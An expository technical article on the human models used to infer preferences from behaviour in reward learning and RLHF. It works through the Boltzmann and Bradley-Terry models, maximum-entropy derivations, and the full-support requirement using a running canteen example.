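# Minimal-assumption human models for learning preferences from behaviour

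## How behaviour becomes evidence about preferences

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. A program that learns by trial and error needs a score to learn from. For chess, the score is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most of what people want from machines is harder to score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. For such tasks, the score can instead be inferred from human behaviour.

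The score is called *reward*, a number for how good an outcome or an action is by the person's own preferences. Nobody can observe reward directly, but observers can see behaviour, sometimes a great deal of it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite Google Maps as the largest published application that they know of. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimate improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists have also long inferred preferences from choices, and they and machine learning researchers independently developed much the same mathematics.

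But behaviour alone does not determine a reward. Suppose a man in a canteen passes the salad and takes the soup. Inferring that he likes soup better relies on the assumption that people tend to take what they like. Someone who preferred salad but always took what he liked least would also take the soup. To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a *human model*, a rule that gives the probability of each action for any reward the person might have. Nobody has a correct rule for real people, so it matters how few assumptions a human model can make and still be useful.

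### The Boltzmann model

The usual choice is the *Boltzmann model*, which Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It makes the probability of an option $a$, for a person with reward $r$,

$$P(a \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, r(b))}$$

where the sum runs over every option on offer. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, and it sets how strongly choice favours better options.

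If the soup is worth 2 to the diner, the curry 1 and the salad 0, and β is 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. He therefore takes the soup about 67% of the time, the curry 24% and the salad 9%. At β = 0 the rewards drop out of the formula and he chooses each dish a third of the time. At β = 3 he takes the soup at 95% of lunches and the salad at about one in 420.

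*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats the Boltzmann model as a description of a person's inability to optimise the true reward. In this model, the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is, and β alone controls how quickly mistakes become rarer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that engineers typically hold β constant across all the people and judgments in a dataset. Doing so treats every departure from the person's reward as uniform random noise.

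### Running the model backwards

Reward learning has to work backwards through the formula, from behaviour to reward. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities about the diner. Either soup, curry and salad are worth 2, 1 and 0 to him, or they are worth 0, 1 and 2. The observer initially considers the two equally likely, and the diner then takes the soup.

Under the first reward that choice had a probability of 67%, and under the second 9%. These two numbers are *likelihoods*: the probability of the observed behaviour on each candidate reward. *Bayesian updating* multiplies the observer's starting probability for each candidate by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

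$$P(r \mid a) \propto P(a \mid r)\, P(r)$$

The first soup raises the probability of the first candidate reward from 50% to 88%. A second soup raises it to 98%, and a salad on the third day lowers it to 88% again. A curry on any day leaves it unchanged, because both candidates give curry a probability of 24%. An action is evidence about preferences only to the extent that the candidate rewards give it different probabilities.

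Choosing lunch is a single decision, but most behaviour is a sequence of decisions. Suppose the diner leaves his desk early to beat the queue. The interruption has a reward of −0.5, but leaving early guarantees the soup. If he stays, he has an even chance of soup and otherwise gets salad. Judged by immediate reward alone, leaving early would suggest that he likes interruptions. The *action value*, or Q-value, explains his choice better. It is the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. Leaving early has an action value of −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and staying has one of 1.

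*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) developed this into a full method. It puts the action value in the exponent, where the canteen example has the reward, and replaces β with a parameter for the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. The method assumes that the person is trying to maximise total reward and that their way of choosing does not change over time. The second assumption lets the observer treat each observed action as separate evidence and multiply the likelihoods together. Instead of comparing two candidate rewards, the method explores a continuous space of them by random sampling. On simulated agents, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of an earlier method that looked for a single best answer.

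### Demonstrations and comparisons

Ramachandran and Amir learned from *demonstrations*, in which the machine watches somebody perform a task. Learning rewards from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Chatbot developers rely heavily on *pairwise comparisons*, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both kinds of data can be treated as choices from a set of options. The Boltzmann formula applies once the observer knows the set, which is the two answers for a comparison and every course of action the person could have taken for a demonstration.

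The scheme covers a surprisingly wide range of behaviour. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over letting it continue, which is also evidence about reward. But Jeon and colleagues also point out that when the options are implicit, the observer has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. If the canteen had run out of curry, the diner's failure to take it is not evidence about their preferences.

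Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the standard procedure they describe, developers first train a chatbot on answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between the chatbot's own answers, fit a reward to those comparisons, and train the chatbot further to earn a high reward. In one of their examples, a question about who the president of South Africa is, one system answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and that preference is the only information a reward model gets from the example.

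With only two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies. Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from paired contests. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The S-shaped curve that turns this difference into a probability is an example of a *link function*. With β = 1, the diner picks soup over curry 73% of the time and soup over salad 88% of the time. Adding 100 to the reward of every dish changes neither figure, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

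*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used comparisons between video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The paper modified the Bradley-Terry curve by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, since people slip at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. With this change, the predicted probability that the better clip wins can't exceed 95%. Bradley-Terry is still used commercially. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot characters in production, describes reward models of this type that guide the chatbot's training.

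### What choices cannot separate

Doubling the reward of every dish in the canteen and halving β leaves each product of β and reward unchanged, so rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5 again give choice probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Choices therefore determine only the product. Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" value of β is vacuous until somebody fixes the scale of the reward.

A convention can fix the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) works with a reward that is a weighted sum of several components and requires the weights to add up to one. Sufficiently varied comparisons then determine the weights and β separately. If β is guessed instead, a wrong guess puts a systematic error in the scale of the recovered rewards, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains for competitive games.

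This is harmless for many purposes, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes neither their order nor, as Ramachandran and Amir remark, the best course of action. It becomes a problem when comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A diner with strong tastes who chooses carelessly leaves the same record as one with mild tastes who chooses carefully, and observing more of their lunches won't distinguish them.

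Behaviour doesn't reveal the sign of β or of the rewards either. Multiplying β and all the rewards by −1 leaves their product unchanged, so the same choices could come from the man who takes whatever he likes least. Only the assumption that β is positive rules him out.

### The proposal

In a December 2020 episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, host Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah discussed a 2019 paper of Shah's on whether a machine could learn people's biases from data instead of having them assumed in advance. The paper's introduction describes many ways in which human choices go wrong, and Filan drew a different lesson from this than Shah had. He suggested that if people are irrational in more ways than anyone can list, perhaps the honest course is to admit ignorance and use the model with the fewest assumptions. For Filan that meant a model of maximum *entropy*, a measure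 of how spread out a probability distribution is, and he gave the Boltzmann model as an example.

Shah's first move was to correct the premise. The model with the most entropy of all is the one that picks an action uniformly at random. Filan pointed out that this still belongs to the Boltzmann family, as the case β = 0. True, said Shah, but nobody could learn anything from it. In the canteen, every dish would have a likelihood of one third under every candidate reward, so the observer's probabilities would end each day exactly where they began. (An argument from entropy does lead to the Boltzmann formula with β above zero, but only with an added constraint on how well the person chooses.)

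He thought a human model only needed to "assign a decent amount of probability to all the actions" and give better actions higher probability.

The first requirement, in its weakest form, is *full support*, meaning that every available action has a probability above zero. The second is a *ranking condition*, meaning that a better action has a higher probability than a worse one. This rules out a person who tends to choose what they like least. Pitis, writing about the design of artificial agents, calls the ranking condition a minimal requirement of rationality.

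Shah made this remark in conversation and hedged it. He said he "mostly" agreed with Filan and wasn't sure he would have agreed when he was working on the paper. He didn't quantify "a decent amount". He called the Boltzmann model "a pretty reasonable model to come out with" from the two requirements, but didn't claim it was the only one. Other models also meet both, such as one that picks the best dish 50% of the time, the next best 30% and the worst 20%, however much better one dish is than another.

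Shah also expected drawbacks. A machine that assumes so little about a person should need more data than one with a model of the person's biases. Where people make systematic mistakes, it would probably infer the wrong reward, because it would treat the mistakes as preferences. For example, a machine that assumes people choose well might observe a man eating cake and infer that he doesn't care how long he lives. Filan objected that the machine would also observe him putting on his seatbelt. Shah replied that it would then infer that he minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes.

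For any finite β above zero, the Boltzmann formula satisfies both full support and the ranking condition, because an exponential is never zero and rises with the reward. This algebra doesn't establish that a real diner is more likely to take the dish he values more. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) observes that standard practice assumes comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, though real ones may not. When they don't, training still produces a reward, the one whose predictions are closest to the data.

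A model can fit the diner's choices perfectly and still give the wrong preferences. Suppose soup, curry and salad are worth 2, 1 and 0 to him, but the curry is at eye level, so he takes it 67% of the time, the soup 24% and the salad 9%. A Boltzmann model with rewards of 1 for soup, 2 for curry and 0 for salad reproduces those figures exactly. Observing more lunches would only strengthen the mistaken inference that he prefers the curry.

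## What makes a model least committal: the maximum-entropy argument

The idea that the Boltzmann model assumes as little as possible comes from physics. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. The rule treats the known facts as constraints and selects the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those that satisfy them. Jaynes argued that any other distribution would contain information that nobody has. He applied this *principle of maximum entropy* to statistical mechanics, where the known fact might be the average energy of a gas, and recovered the rules that physicists already used, including Boltzmann's formula. The same formula describes the diner in the canteen if reward replaces energy and the sign is reversed, but it is less clear that Jaynes's argument for the formula still applies.

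### Entropy on the canteen menu

The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

The quantity $-\ln p(a)$ measures how surprising it would be for the diner to take dish $a$. It is 0 for a certainty, 0.69 for an even chance and 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred event. Entropy is the average surprise. If the diner always takes the soup, entropy is 0. At the Boltzmann frequencies of 67%, 24% and 9% it is 0.83, and at 50%, 30% and 20% it is 1.03. If he takes each dish a third of the time, entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest value possible with three options.

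By Jaynes's rule, an observer who knows only that the probabilities add up to one must therefore give each of the three dishes a probability of one third. Shah dismissed this model as useless for learning. His objection applies to any constraint that leaves reward out, because the resulting probabilities can't depend on reward. Learning from the diner's choices requires assuming some connection between what he takes and what he values.

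### Deriving the Boltzmann formula

The usual connection is an average. Suppose the observer knows that soup, curry and salad are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the diner, and that his choices earn him an average reward of $m$. If $m$ is 1.575, many patterns of choice still fit. He could take soup 57.5% of the time and curry the rest, or soup 79% of the time and salad the rest. Jaynes's rule picks out one pattern by solving

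$$\max_p \; -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p(a) = 1, \quad \sum_a p(a)\,r(a) = m$$

The standard method attaches a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to each constraint. With λ as the price on the first and β on the second, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) + \lambda\Big(\sum_a p(a) - 1\Big) + \beta\Big(\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) - m\Big)$$

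At the maximum, a small change in any one probability leaves $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(a)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p(a) - 1 + \lambda + \beta\, r(a) = 0$$

and solving for $p(a)$ gives

$$p(a) = e^{\lambda - 1}\, e^{\beta r(a)}$$

The first factor is the same for every dish. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it equals one divided by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the Boltzmann formula. Entropy is concave and has a single peak under these constraints, so there is only one solution.

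The rationality parameter β is the Lagrange multiplier on the reward constraint, and the required average reward determines its value. Random choice earns an average of 1 on this menu, which gives β = 0. An average of about 1.575 gives β = 1, and one of 1.948 gives β = 3. β also measures how fast the greatest attainable entropy falls as the required average rises, so at β = 1, raising the average by 0.01 lowers that entropy by about 0.01.

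Both of Shah's requirements follow from this calculation. Full support follows because the curve $-p\ln p$ is infinitely steep at zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability to a dish that has none always raises the total entropy. The ranking condition follows when $m$ is above 1, because β is then positive. Below 1, β is negative and the formula describes a diner who mostly takes what he likes least. Setting $m$ above 1 assumes that the diner does better than chance, and maximising entropy supplies the rest of the ranking. This assumption is weaker than the ranking condition, since a diner who takes soup 79% of the time and salad otherwise also does better than chance, although he never takes the curry he prefers to salad.

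Jeon and colleagues give the derivation a psychological reading. They model a *satisficing* person, Herbert Simon's term for someone who settles for an option that is good enough, by letting the person's expected reward fall short of the best available by an amount ε. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. On the canteen menu, a shortfall of 0.425 gives β = 1, a shortfall of 1 gives β = 0, and β grows without limit as the shortfall approaches zero. But the Boltzmann diner's choices are good enough only on average, whereas Simon's satisficer takes something above a threshold every time. If the diner's threshold were 1, he would never eat salad, yet the Boltzmann diner eats it at about one lunch in eleven.

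### The safest forecast

The phrase "information that nobody has" is hard to define, and a second defence of maximum entropy avoids it. *Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle, 1982) recasts the problem as a game, and *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) proves the result for any number of constraints on averages.

In the canteen version of the game, the observer first announces a probability $p(a)$ for each dish $a$. An opponent then chooses any true probabilities for the diner that give an average reward of 1.575. The diner takes a dish, and the observer receives a penalty equal to the surprise, $-\ln p(a)$, for that dish.

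If the observer announces the Boltzmann probabilities, the penalty is 0.41 for soup, 1.41 for curry and 2.41 for salad. Each extra unit of reward lowers the penalty by β, which is 1 here. The average penalty therefore depends only on the average reward, and is 2.41 − 1.575, or 0.83, whichever distribution the opponent chooses. No other announcement can guarantee an average penalty this low, because the opponent can always make the Boltzmann probabilities the true ones, and the announcement with the lowest average penalty against any true distribution is that distribution itself. If the Boltzmann probabilities were the true ones, an observer who announced 72%, 14% and 14% would have an average penalty of 0.88. An observer who gave salad no chance would have an infinite penalty the first time the diner chose it.

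Grünwald also explains the result in terms of gambling. Suppose the observer bets on the diner's lunch every day at odds that pay 3 for every 1 staked, and reinvests everything. Splitting the money among the dishes in the Boltzmann proportions multiplies the observer's money by about 1.3 per lunch in the long run, for every pattern of choice with the right average. Any other split does worse against at least one such pattern. This advice applies only to repeated bets. Someone betting once to maximise expected winnings would put everything on soup.

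This is an advantage over Jaynes's version because it specifies exactly what the observer gains, which is protection against bad forecasts of what the diner will eat.

### When deciding well is costly

Other routes to the Boltzmann formula begin with the diner instead of the observer. Some start from random fluctuations in how much he values each dish, or from a rule about how the odds behave when the menu changes. Braun, Ortega and colleagues, in *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality*, start from the cost of making a decision. Their decision-maker has default probabilities $p_0$, the ones he would act on without thinking, and departing from them uses up resources. He chooses $p$ to maximise

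$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

where the second sum measures how far $p$ has moved from the default and α is the cost per unit. The solution is

$$p(a) \propto p_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\alpha\big)$$

With a uniform default, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/α. Suppose α is 1 and the diner would otherwise pick at random. Always finding the soup gives him a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.10, for a net of 0.90. Picking at random gives him an average reward of 1 with no penalty. Choosing with the Boltzmann probabilities gives him an average reward of 1.575 minus a penalty of 0.27, for a net of 1.31, which is the most he can get.

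The logarithm in the cost comes from an argument about gases. Squeezing a gas into a smaller volume takes work in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two volumes. This doesn't establish that a hungry man's deliberation follows the same law, which is an empirical question.

The default matters just as much. If the curry is at eye level, the diner might, without thinking, choose soup 20% of the time, curry 60% and salad 20%. The same formula with α = 1 then gives 45% soup, 49% curry and 6% salad. He chooses curry most often although he values soup more, so the ranking condition fails even though he is making the best possible use of limited effort. Braun and colleagues also derive the exponential link from axioms, but their axioms define the preferred option as the one a decision-maker is more likely to choose. Under that definition nobody can habitually choose the dish he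 likes less, so an observer can't use it to separate the diner's preferences from his habits.

### Where the average reward comes from

As a defence of the Boltzmann model for reward learning, the maximum-entropy argument has four premises:

1. The observer knows the diner's average reward and nothing else about how he chooses.
2. The observer has the right list of options and counts each of them once.
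3. The entropy defined above is the right measure of how little a distribution assumes.
4. The safest model for predicting choices is also safe for inferring rewards.

The average reward is the weakest point of the argument. An observer can't measure a diner's average reward the way a physicist can learn a gas's average energy from its temperature. Calculating it would take a record of his lunches and the value he puts on each dish, but those values are what the observer is trying to find out. The figure of 1.575 is therefore an assumption. It also depends on the units, since doubling every reward turns it into 3.15.

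A stipulation might be harmless if the same number worked for every menu, but the argument has to be made again for each one. If the curry runs out and β stays at 1, the diner takes soup 88% of the time. If he still tolerates an average shortfall of 0.425, he takes it 79% of the time and β drops to 0.65. If the salad runs out and the curry is back, he takes soup 73% of the time under the first assumption and 57.5% under the second. Maximum entropy supports the shape of the formula on each menu separately, but it gives no reason to hold β constant between menus, which engineers usually do.

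The same difficulty arises when the observer compares candidate rewards. If the dishes are worth only 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to a diner, he can't fall short by 0.425 even if he eats salad every day. The observer has to decide in advance how well the diner would do under each reward he might have, and those decisions affect the likelihoods.

Even when an observer can measure an average, treating it as a constraint takes a further step, because Jaynes's rule concerns the average of a probability distribution and the observer sees the average of a finite record. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for equating the two unsatisfactory. A commenter on the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* makes a related complaint. An observer who knows only the average could start with a probability for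 every possible sequence of results, discard the sequences with the wrong average, and predict from the rest. This is ordinary Bayesian updating and doesn't use entropy, so the commenter asks why maximising entropy should give the right answer.

A calculation for the canteen suggests part of the reply. In this example, 40 lunches have a total reward of 63, an average of 1.575. If every sequence of 40 lunches is equally likely to begin with, the sequences that reach this total have average shares of 66.3% soup, 24.9% curry and 8.8% salad. The Boltzmann shares are close but not identical, at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. *Entropy and Uncertainty* (2022), the online edition of a 1986 essay by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, establishes equivalence with a Bayesian model only for a narrower kind of constraint. Treating all sequences as equally likely also assumes that the diner picks at random and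 merely happened to average 1.575. An observer who thought the diner might have fixed habits would start from different probabilities and reach a different prediction.

### How to count the options

Grünwald illustrates the counting problem with an example that has three outcomes and no constraint. One person distinguishes all three and gives each a probability of 1/3. Another can't tell the second and third apart, so they count as one outcome and the first gets a probability of 1/2. Both people have followed Jaynes's rule, but they give the same event different probabilities. In the canteen, salad has a probability of 1/3 if the menu lists soup, curry and salad, and 1/2 if it lists hot food and salad.

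A constraint on the average doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the canteen serves its salad on blue plates and white plates, the diner doesn't care which, and the observer lists them as two options. With the average still at 1.575, the total probability of salad rises from 9.0% to 11.4% and β rises from 1 to 1.25. (Duplicate options cause trouble for the Boltzmann model even when β stays fixed, a problem that belongs to its independence assumption.)

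The remedy is to decide beforehand how much weight each option gets, such as one half for each plate of salad, and to maximise entropy relative to those weights. Grünwald shows that once the weights are fixed, redescribing the outcomes makes no difference, as long as the new description can still express the constraint. The symmetry of a die's faces suggests equal weights, but human behaviour seldom offers a comparable guide. A person who drives to work could have taken any of several routes at any of many speeds, and nothing about driving determines how many options that makes. The weights multiply the exponentials just as the default probabilities do in the information-cost formula, so choosing them amounts to choosing what the person would do if reward made no difference.

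### Why this entropy

Claude Shannon's formula, $-\sum p \ln p$, isn't the only measure of spread. The best-known argument for it comes from John Shore and Rodney Johnson, who asked what conditions any consistent method of inference must satisfy and concluded that only Shannon's formula meets them. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) restate the conditions in plain terms in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*. The method should give a single answer, and relabelling the outcomes should not change it. Reasoning about a group of outcomes separately should give the same result as reasoning about it as part of the whole. With no information, the answer should be uniform.

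The dispute is about the remaining condition, which concerns separate systems. Suppose the diner also chooses each morning between the bus and his bicycle, and the observer has one constraint on his lunches and another on his travel. A mild condition requires the prediction about lunch to be the same whether the observer considers lunch alone or together with travel. A stronger one also requires the observer to treat the two choices as statistically independent. Ferro and colleagues report that Shore and Johnson's proof relies on the stronger condition, and they remark that having no information about a connection is different from knowing that there is none. With the mild condition, a family of entropies qualifies, built on $\sum p^q$ for different values of $q$, with Shannon's as the case where $q$ approaches 1.

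This agrees with an older criticism by Uffink (1997), whose *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* reviews the uniqueness proofs and concludes that they are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, take the other side, arguing that Rényi entropy, a prominent member of the wider family, breaks Shore and Johnson's conditions and introduces biases that the data don't support.

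The choice of entropy changes the diner's probabilities. With $q = 2$ and an average reward of 1.575, the least committal probabilities are 62% soup, 33% curry and 5% salad. They are linear in the rewards rather than exponential. If the average reward rises above about 1.67, the probability of salad is exactly zero, so the distribution no longer has full support.

The forecasting game leads to the same alternative if its penalty is changed. Doyle wondered whether he had rigged the rules to favour maximum entropy. He justified the logarithmic penalty partly by arguing that the surprises of independent events should add up. Weather forecasters have long used squared error instead, and under that penalty too, an observer who knows the true probabilities does best on average by announcing them. With squared error, the safest forecast for the canteen is the straight-line one, including its zero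 probabilities. The exponential formula, and its guarantee that every action has a nonzero probability, depend on the logarithmic penalty.

One practical reason to adopt the stronger independence condition in reward learning is that methods such as Ramachandran and Amir's already assume independence when they multiply the likelihoods of separate actions. But real choices often violate this condition. For example, lack of sleep may make someone choose carelessly both at the bus stop and in the canteen.

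### Minimising entropy instead

In *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization*, Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues (2018) keep Shannon's entropy and the constraint on the average, but minimise entropy instead of maximising it. Their agent gives up a fixed amount of expected reward to explore. Among patterns with the same average, they identify lower entropy with lower risk, so a cautious agent minimises it. They separately require that a better action is never less probable than a worse one, a rule that a maximiser doesn't need when the average is above chance. Without this rule, the diner would minimise entropy by eating soup 79% of the time and salad the rest.

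Maximising entropy gives one answer, but minimising it gives several, each with lower entropy than any pattern close to it. One of them is *ε-greedy* choice, a standard rule in reinforcement learning under which an agent usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. (This ε is a probability, not Jeon and colleagues' shortfall.) In another, the diner only ever chooses soup or curry. All four patterns in the table have an average reward of 1.575.

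| Pattern of choice | Soup | Curry | Salad | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| Straight line ($q = 2$) | 62.1% | 33.3% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| ε-greedy | 71.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 0.79 |
| Soup and curry only | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 0.68 |

At this average, entropy is lowest overall when the diner chooses only soup and curry. Above an average of about 1.76, the ε-greedy distribution has the lowest entropy, so the diner's probabilities jump from 76%, 24% and 0% to 84%, 8% and 8%. Allahverdyan and colleagues describe such sudden switches as a feature of the entropy-minimising agent. They also describe its ability to distinguish between two actions that are almost equally good, which a Boltzmann agent takes about equally often.

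None of this refutes Jaynes, whose rule was about an observer's ignorance rather than the diner's caution. It does count against reading the Boltzmann model as a description of people. Maximum and minimum entropy start from the same average reward but give different predictions about whether the diner ever eats salad, so the average reward can't favour either of them. The ε-greedy pattern also treats curry and salad alike, so an observer using it could never learn which of the two he prefers.

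### From forecasts to preferences

The guarantee covers only forecasts of behaviour for a reward that is already known, even if the observer has the right average, menu and entropy. Grünwald warns against treating the maximum-entropy distribution as a guess at the truth. He suggests regarding it as "wrong yet useful", a good strategy for some prediction tasks and a poor one for others. A constraint on the average determines only quantities that are linear in the reward. For example, if the diner's average reward is 1.575, his true probability of choosing curry could be anything from 0% to 42.5%.

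The guarantee does not cover inferring a reward, among other tasks. The diner from the earlier example likes soup best but takes the eye-level curry 67% of the time, soup 24% and salad 9%. His choices average 1.155 by his own values, so he does better than chance and satisfies the constraint, although he breaks the ranking condition. The matching Boltzmann model has β = 0.234. If the observer knows his true rewards, the average penalty is 1.08 per lunch, exactly as the theorem implies.

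Now suppose the observer doesn't know the rewards, keeps β at 0.234, and compares the true rewards with a candidate that swaps those for soup and curry. The false candidate has an average penalty of only 0.98. If the two are equally likely at first, after 50 lunches at these frequencies the odds are nearly 140 to 1 that he prefers the curry.

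## First requirement: some probability on every action

Full support, the first of Shah's two requirements, has to hold whatever the person's reward turns out to be:

$$P(a \mid r) > 0 \quad \text{for every available action } a \text{ and every candidate reward } r$$

The model must give every action some probability, even actions the person never takes. If an observer expects a diner to eat salad at one lunch in eleven and the diner never does, the error does little harm. But an observer who thought salad impossible cannot account for the first one the diner eats.

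### What a zero does

Suppose soup, curry and salad are again worth 2, 1 and 0 to the diner, and over ten lunches he takes the soup nine times and the salad once. An observer models him as a perfect optimiser, who always takes the best dish and picks at random if several tie. Under the true reward, this model gives each soup choice a probability of 1 and the salad choice a probability of 0. The product of the ten likelihoods is 0, so Bayes' rule sets the probability of the true reward to 0. No later evidence can raise it, because each update multiplies 0 by another likelihood.

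The reversed reward, with values of 0, 1 and 2, also has a likelihood of zero, because the diner chose soup nine times. The only rewards left are those under which soup and salad tie for best, such as one with values of 2, 1 and 2. The observer concludes that the diner doesn't care which of the two he eats, and may not doubt this even after seeing the nine-to-one split. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ignores how often an optimal person takes each of several tied actions, on the grounds that these frequencies would not normally convey anything about the reward.

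Many methods look for the single reward with the highest likelihood rather than updating probabilities. In practice they minimise the total surprise, $-\sum \ln P(a \mid r)$, as Christiano and colleagues did with their comparisons of video clips. The one salad makes this total infinite for the true reward, however well that reward explains the other nine lunches.

The Boltzmann model has no such difficulty. The exponentials add up to the same total for the true reward and the reversed one, so the totals cancel when the observer compares them. At β = 1 this leaves

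$$\frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{reversed})} = \frac{(e^{2})^{9} \times e^{0}}{(e^{0})^{9} \times e^{2}} = e^{16} \approx 8.9 \text{ million}$$

The one salad counts against the truth by a factor of $e^2$, and the nine soups count in its favour by a factor of $e^{18}$.

### How much probability is "decent"

In his interview with Filan, Shah asked for a "decent amount" of probability, which is more than full support requires. A probability of one in a billion is above zero, so it never permanently rules out the true reward, but in practice it can have much the same effect as ruling it out.

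One way to measure how heavily a model penalises a mistake is to divide the probability of the best action by the probability of the mistake, with both calculated from the true reward. In the Boltzmann model, this ratio is $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward lost})$. Taking the salad instead of the soup loses 2, so the ratio is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 10. An ε-greedy model with ε = 0.1 gives the best dish a probability of 93.3% and the others 3.3% each, so the ratio is 28 for any mistake, however much reward it loses.

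A severe penalty does harm when the observer compares the true reward with the reward that values soup and salad equally, as in the table. At β = 10, that alternative gives soup a probability of nearly a half, so each soup can favour the true reward by a factor of at most about 2. The penalty does no harm when the alternative is the reverse of the true reward, because each soup is then as much evidence for the true reward as a salad is against it, and there are nine soups.

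| Human model | One soup multiplies the odds on the truth by | One salad divides them by | After nine soups and one salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | 2 | infinity | truth eliminated |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 2.0 | 243 million | 470,000 to 1 against the truth |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 26 to 1 for the truth |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 13 to 1 for the truth |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 1 for the truth |

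At β = 10, the diner would have to eat 28 soups to make up for one salad, compared with four at β = 1. The model with β = 10 gives every action some probability, but on this record it makes the same mistake as the perfect optimiser.

A simple way to prevent this is to mix some random choice into the model. Suppose the observer assumes that the person picks at random from the $n$ options with probability ε and otherwise follows some other rule. Every action then has a probability of at least ε/n, and no single choice can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by more than

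$$\frac{1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/n}{\varepsilon/n}$$

With three dishes and ε = 0.1, one choice can shift the odds by a factor of at most 28, whatever the other rule is. Christiano and colleagues assume that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the shift to a factor of 19 per comparison. The protection weakens as the number of options grows. With a thousand options and the same ε, one choice can shift the odds by a factor of about 9,000.

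### Overestimating rationality

The table suggests that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this on simulated people. They used a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner and a reward for each colour. The learner had to infer the four rewards from five pieces of feedback, which could be demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop a robot. One version of the learner always assumed that β was 1, another first estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew, and a third had the true value.

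When the simulated person was much noisier than β = 1, the first version had significantly higher *regret* (the reward lost by acting on the inferred values instead of the true ones) than the other two, which performed about equally well. When the person was less noisy than β = 1, assuming β = 1 added little regret. But underestimating β did increase the error in the reward numbers themselves.

The same pattern appeared when the simulated people had a systematic bias. When they gave too little weight to the future, lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the first version closer to the others, and raising it to 5 made it worse. In one test the simulated people were both short-sighted and overly attentive to the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with an estimated β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases, where 1 is no better than random. Estimating β didn't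 help with people who were too optimistic.

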